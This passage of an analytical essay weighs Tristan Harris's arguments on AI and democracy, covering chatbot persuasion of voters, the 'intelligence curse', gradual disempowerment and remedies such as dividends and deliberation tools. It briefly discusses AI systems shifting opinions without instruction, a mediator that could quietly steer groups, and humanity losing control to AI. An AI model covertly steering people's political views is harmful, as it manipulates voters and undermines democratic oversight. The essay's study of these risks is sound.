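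The follow-up surveys give some reason to doubt that a bot would gain much from talking to a voter for six years. If the effect of a conversation mostly disappears within ten months, most of the bot's influence would come from conversations in the last few months before the election. But repetition might make opinions last, or trust might make each conversation more effective. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people to companions with and without a political purpose and following them for months, but nobody has run one yet.

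### From opinions to votes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 percent of voters have a persuasive conversation with an AI, and 5 percent of those switch from one main candidate to the other. Then 0.1 percent of all voters switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 0.2 points. That would change the winner only if the margin would otherwise have been smaller than 0.2 points.

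The 5 percent figure is invented but not absurd. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about one in 25 Americans in the *Nature* study reported a change in voting intention, as did about one in ten Canadians and Poles. Some of them might have changed their minds without the chatbot. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the researcher Lisa Argyle says the American figure is low because the bot makes people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate but doesn't change their view of their own candidate.

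| Invented case | Net share of voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% have the conversation and 5% of them switch | 0.1% | 0.2 points |
| 20% have the conversation | 1% | 2 points |
| 2% have it, but only a third of the switches last until election day | 0.03% | 0.07 points |
| 2% have it, and the other side wins half as many voters the same way | 0.05% | 0.1 points |
| 20% have it, a third of the switches last, and the other side wins half as many | 0.17% | 0.33 points |

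Trump's narrowest state victory in 2024 was in Wisconsin, by about 0.9 points. Only the second case would have overturned it. Any of the five cases could have changed the result in Florida in 2000, where 537 votes decided the presidency.

The other side can also counter this persuasion without a chatbot of its own. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the AI was biased against their party cut its persuasive effect by 28 percent. That would reduce the 0.1 percent in the first case to about 0.07 percent. The most important question is how many voters would have such a conversation, because that makes a much bigger difference than the warning.

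### Voters who can leave

Skeptics point out that nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. Vargiu and Nai note that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers, agrees that it is hard to get people to engage with a campaign's bot, according to Waldron. Participants in the *Science* experiments did continue longer than they had to, averaging seven exchanges when two were enough to collect their fee. But people who sign up for surveys are probably more patient than those who get a text from a campaign.

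Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. We can't tell from the experiments how many people reply or how long they keep talking.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people now talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Many start these conversations themselves, and the chatbots normally have no instructions to persuade anyone.

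Chatbots may change people's opinions even when they aren't instructed to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found such shifts, which were larger among people who initially disagreed with the AI. Across the electorate, these shifts would add up if chatbots leaned the same way and cancel out if they leaned in different directions. The company that makes a chatbot can choose which way it leans, but a campaign that doesn't run the chatbot cannot.

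## Who holds power when AI does the work

If companies can choose which way their chatbots lean, it matters a great deal who controls those companies. In a 2023 post for The Connector, Micah Sifry complained that Harris and Raskin neglected this, dwelling on "the supposed power of tools and platforms" and passing over corporations, the state and the oligarchs who capture the state. He gave the example of a federal advisory committee on AI that had just endorsed its first report. Of its 26 members, 12 came from technology companies, three represented public interest groups and one came from the labor movement.

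Harris has since made concentrated power one of his main themes. In March 2026 he said on the podcast The Great Simplification that businesses would stop paying wages and pay five or six AI companies instead, and he asked what could restrain owners worth trillions of dollars. This answers part of Sifry's complaint, because corporations and governments are now central to his account. But Harris still starts from the technology and works out who will gain power from it, whereas Sifry was talking about people who already had power and would use it to shape the rules for AI.

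### "Let it rip" and "lock it down"

*The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the text of a TED talk Harris gave in April 2025, describes two directions society could take with AI. "Let it rip" means spreading AI as widely as possible. Developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and 16-year-old gets the latest tools. Harris expects chaos, because the same tools help people flood the internet with deepfakes, run scams, attack infrastructure and misuse biology. "Lock it down" means letting only a few trusted companies or states run powerful AI. Harris expects dystopia, with extreme concentrations of wealth or a government that watches everyone.

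He draws these as the two axes of a graph, so a society can score high on both. The United States arguably already does, since a few companies own the most capable models while anyone can download a somewhat older one and use it to clone a voice.

Harris's alternative is a "narrow path" on which "power is matched with responsibility". This sets a condition for a good policy without specifying one. For example, a developer may have to decide whether to publish the weights of a powerful model. Publishing them spreads the power to people whom nobody can hold responsible, and the model can't be recalled, while keeping them private leaves the power with the developer. The narrow path rules out doing either carelessly, but it doesn't determine which the developer should choose.

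Harris more or less concedes this. He says that once everyone agrees the current path is insane, they should coordinate to find another, "even if we don't know what it is yet." By contrast, two of the precedents he cites, the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, specified exactly what governments had to stop. By April 2026 he had a similarly specific proposal. In a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that letting an AI system repeatedly redesign itself with no human involved should be a crime punishable by jail time.

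Harris also cautions in the talk that the whole choice "assumes that AI's power is controllable," and he doubts that it is. If he is right, sharing AI out fairly would not help, and the argument about concentrated power would not apply, because the people holding AI would not really be in charge of it.

### The intelligence curse

Harris credits the economic part of his argument to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine think AI could have a similar effect on any country.

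The argument is that as AI does more and more jobs better or more cheaply than people can, employers will replace their workers. Workers who aren't needed couldn't bargain for higher pay or achieve anything by striking. The government would get its money mainly from taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on ordinary people, so it would gain little by educating people or keeping them healthy. People would still have the vote, but they would have lost the economic leverage that helped to make governments respect it.

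An invented state budget of 100 units shows how the incentives change.

| Source of revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | 50 | 10 |
| Taxes on spending, property and so on | 38 | 25 |
| Taxes on company profits, mostly from AI in the second case | 12 | 65 |

The company tax share in the first column is close to the 11.5 percent that *The Intelligence Curse* gives for the average OECD country in 2022. The 65 in the second column falls between the shares of revenue that Norway (about 30 percent) and Saudi Arabia (about 75 percent) get from oil.

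Suppose that a training program costs 3 units and raises everyone's wages by a tenth. In the first case it brings in 5 units of extra wage tax and more than pays for itself. In the second it brings in only 1, so a finance minister who looks only at the budget will cancel it. Workers also lose leverage over the government, while companies gain it. If a tenth of the workforce stopped working, the government would lose 5 units of wage tax in the first case and 1 in the second. If companies moved a tenth of their profits abroad, it would lose 1.2 units in the first case and 6.5 in the second. The government is no poorer in the second case, but it has to please the companies.

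*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to culture as well as the economy and the state. It argues that these systems have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them, and that this need fades as AI takes over the work, even if AI only improves gradually and nobody tries to seize control.

Drago and Laine expect power to end up with a small group of people, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think that all of humanity could lose it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts the danger from a small group of owners and officials but finds little reason to think those people would lose power too, provided that AI systems follow their instructions. A possible answer is that a leader who overrules the AI will lose to a rival who doesn't. Ordinary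 voters lose their influence in either case, so the disagreement matters little for democracy.

### Is AI replacing workers?

Harris said on The Great Simplification that a Stanford study had already found a 16 percent job loss in entry-level work exposed to AI. The study's finding was narrower. Using payroll records up to 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 16 percent relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had done fine. Around the same time, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Both studies cover a period before companies had the AI agents of 2026, so neither provides much evidence about what those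 agents will do.

Harris also says in the April conversation that subscriptions and advertising can't repay the money AI companies have taken on, and that only replacing the "$50 trillion labor economy" can. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October, which is about 1.5 percent of $50 trillion. The industry could recover such sums by capturing a few percent of what the world pays for labor, perhaps by selling tools that make workers more productive. The companies would surely like to earn more, but they don't need to replace all workers to repay their debts.

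His best argument is that AI differs from earlier machines because it can take over many kinds of mental work at once. A farmhand replaced by a tractor could find an office job, but an accountant replaced by AI may find that it has reached the next profession too. The main reply is that the transition may be slow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept, in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), that AI's abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect slower changes in people and organizations to set the pace of its effects. A slow transition would not refute the intelligence curse, but it would give people years in which they still had jobs and votes and could see what was coming. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, and worried voters might well interrupt it.

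### Taxes, oil and the vote

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, support the step about taxes. In their model, as the owners of capital come to receive nearly all income, the most a government can raise by taxing labor shrinks toward zero as a share of output. The government can still tax consumption, and if AI systems eventually absorb much of the economy's output themselves, it can tax the capital those systems hold, at around 4 percent a year in a simple version of the model. Korinek and Lockwood are working out what a government should do if it wants to look after its people, but Drago and Laine doubt that it would still want to.

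The answer depends on how much of a voter's influence comes from paying taxes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another response to Kulveit and colleagues, doubts that the link is crucial. The example of retired people gives good reason to share that doubt. They pay little tax on wages and cost governments a great deal, yet politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that voters can have influence without earning taxable wages. But most workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, so pensioners have allies with economic leverage, and a jobless majority might not have such allies.

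Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, and political scientists disagree about what they show. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons confuse the effects of oil with other differences between countries. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy in about 1980, after many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

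Norway is the best-known country to have escaped the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. Its example is only partly encouraging for rich democracies, because Norwegians kept their jobs after the oil arrived and about 70 percent of the state's revenue still comes from elsewhere. The intelligence curse is supposed to remove people's jobs as well as give the government another source of money.

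If Andersen and Ross are right, it also matters who collects the money. Oil seems to harm democracy when it frees a government from needing its citizens. AI income goes first to private companies, most of them American or Chinese. A country with no large AI company could lose much of its wage tax and get little in return. Its government would then be weak and short of money, unlike one that oil has made rich and unaccountable. Neither Harris's account nor the invented budget above covers this case, which may be the most common.

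Autocracies with oil don't all treat people the same way, either. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. Oman cut child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which leads rulers to build hospitals.

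Harris warns that mass unemployment would bring "mutually assured political revolution" in the United States and China. In March he linked the French Revolution to 20 percent unemployment, though nobody has reliable unemployment statistics for it, and in April he said it had taken the same rate to produce fascism in Germany. This warning is in tension with his claim that people without work lose their political power, because people who can bring down governments still have it. Both can be true only if the power to revolt lasts for a while and then disappears. Drago and Laine expect that to happen, because AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would let a government spot and suppress an uprising without relying on loyal human soldiers. The last step of the intelligence curse therefore depends more on who controls the police and the army than on who pays the taxes.

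### The power of the AI companies

Harris said in March that Anthropic's revenue was growing tenfold every year and could reach a trillion dollars. Fortune reported in November that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. But growth from the previous quarter had slowed to 47 percent, a rate that would increase revenue a little under fivefold over a year. Anthropic also made an operating loss that quarter, and governments can't rely on profit taxes from companies that don't make a profit.

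Competition may keep those profits down. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading commercial ones. If this continues, AI companies' customers will get much of the benefit, and no single company will be able to charge the whole economy monopoly prices.

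Cheap AI makes replacing workers more attractive, though. The gains go to the owners of the businesses that replace them and of the land, electricity and chips those businesses need. Falling prices are therefore a good reason to doubt that five or six AI companies will end up with all the wealth, but not that most people could lose their bargaining power.

AI companies can also buy political influence long before their technology replaces any workers. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favors light regulation of AI, announced more than $100 million in backing in August 2025 from donors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger rules. This split leaves politicians some room to choose. Political spending is the kind of power Sifry had in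 mind, and explaining it requires no new theory about AI.

### What Harris would do about it

In the TED talk, Harris proposes product liability as a defense against chaos. A company would have to pay for foreseeable harm that its AI causes, as a carmaker does for faulty brakes. He added in April 2026 that the law should treat AI as a product, not a person. His reason was that Character.AI, a chatbot company, had responded to a lawsuit over a child's suicide by claiming that users have a right to hear its chatbot's speech. Liability would help people injured by AI, but it wouldn't change who earns the income from AI. It might also favor the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers and insurance.

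Harris proposes guarding against dystopia by protecting whistleblowers, some of whom have given up millions of dollars in stock options to speak out, and by campaigning against pervasive surveillance. Whistleblowers can reveal what a company is hiding, but someone else needs the power to act on it. Limits on surveillance matter more than their brief mention in the talk suggests. If Eibl and Hertog are right, people whose work has no economic value depend on being able to organize, and a government that reads every message can stop them from organizing.

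Sharing the income is the most direct remedy for the intelligence curse. Harris wants an "intelligence dividend" modeled on Norway's fund and Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly sum from the state's oil wealth. Korinek and Lockwood favor setting up such funds early, along with "windfall clauses", in which companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. They see these partly as insurance, since a public stake in AI companies would be worth most if AI took over much of the economy.

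Alaska has no income tax and has long depended on oil, yet it remains a democracy in which candidates compete over the size of the dividend. But in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide how much to pay. A dividend that politicians can cut gives people an income without much power. Korinek and Lockwood also discuss giving people their own shares in AI companies, which would probably be harder to take back.

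Harris's most ambitious idea is to use AI to improve democracy, and his model is the work of Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Taiwan has used Polis, a program in which people write short statements about an issue and vote on one another's. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike and highlights the statements that win support across the groups. In 2024, when scammers were using deepfakes of celebrities in investment ads, Tang's ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and brought about 450 of them together to deliberate online. Taiwan then passed a law requiring platforms to verify who is paying for such ads.

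In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on an AI mediator they had tested with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support, the members criticized the leading one, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The advantage over human mediators is modest, but the AI can serve thousands of groups at once. Whoever runs it could also quietly steer those groups, and Google DeepMind, which ran this one, has a large stake in AI policy.

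Deliberation can show a government what its citizens agree on, but it can't make the government act on it. It would therefore be most useful while people still have economic leverage, to help them agree on measures, such as a public fund, that would be much harder to win later. Harris also now puts his hopes in public pressure. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (September 15, 2026), he says that the public and Congress could push the heads of the AI companies to cooperate, and that other countries could force the United States and China to act.

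Sifry would probably like this better than the 2023 talk, in which Harris praised *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, for helping to cool the arms race. Sifry objected that Americans had built a movement before the film aired in 1983, with ballot initiatives across the country and a rally of a million people in Central Park. Harris still credits the film, but he now also talks about a "human movement". However, his list of the people who most need to see the evidence about AI begins with major investors and "the top banking families".
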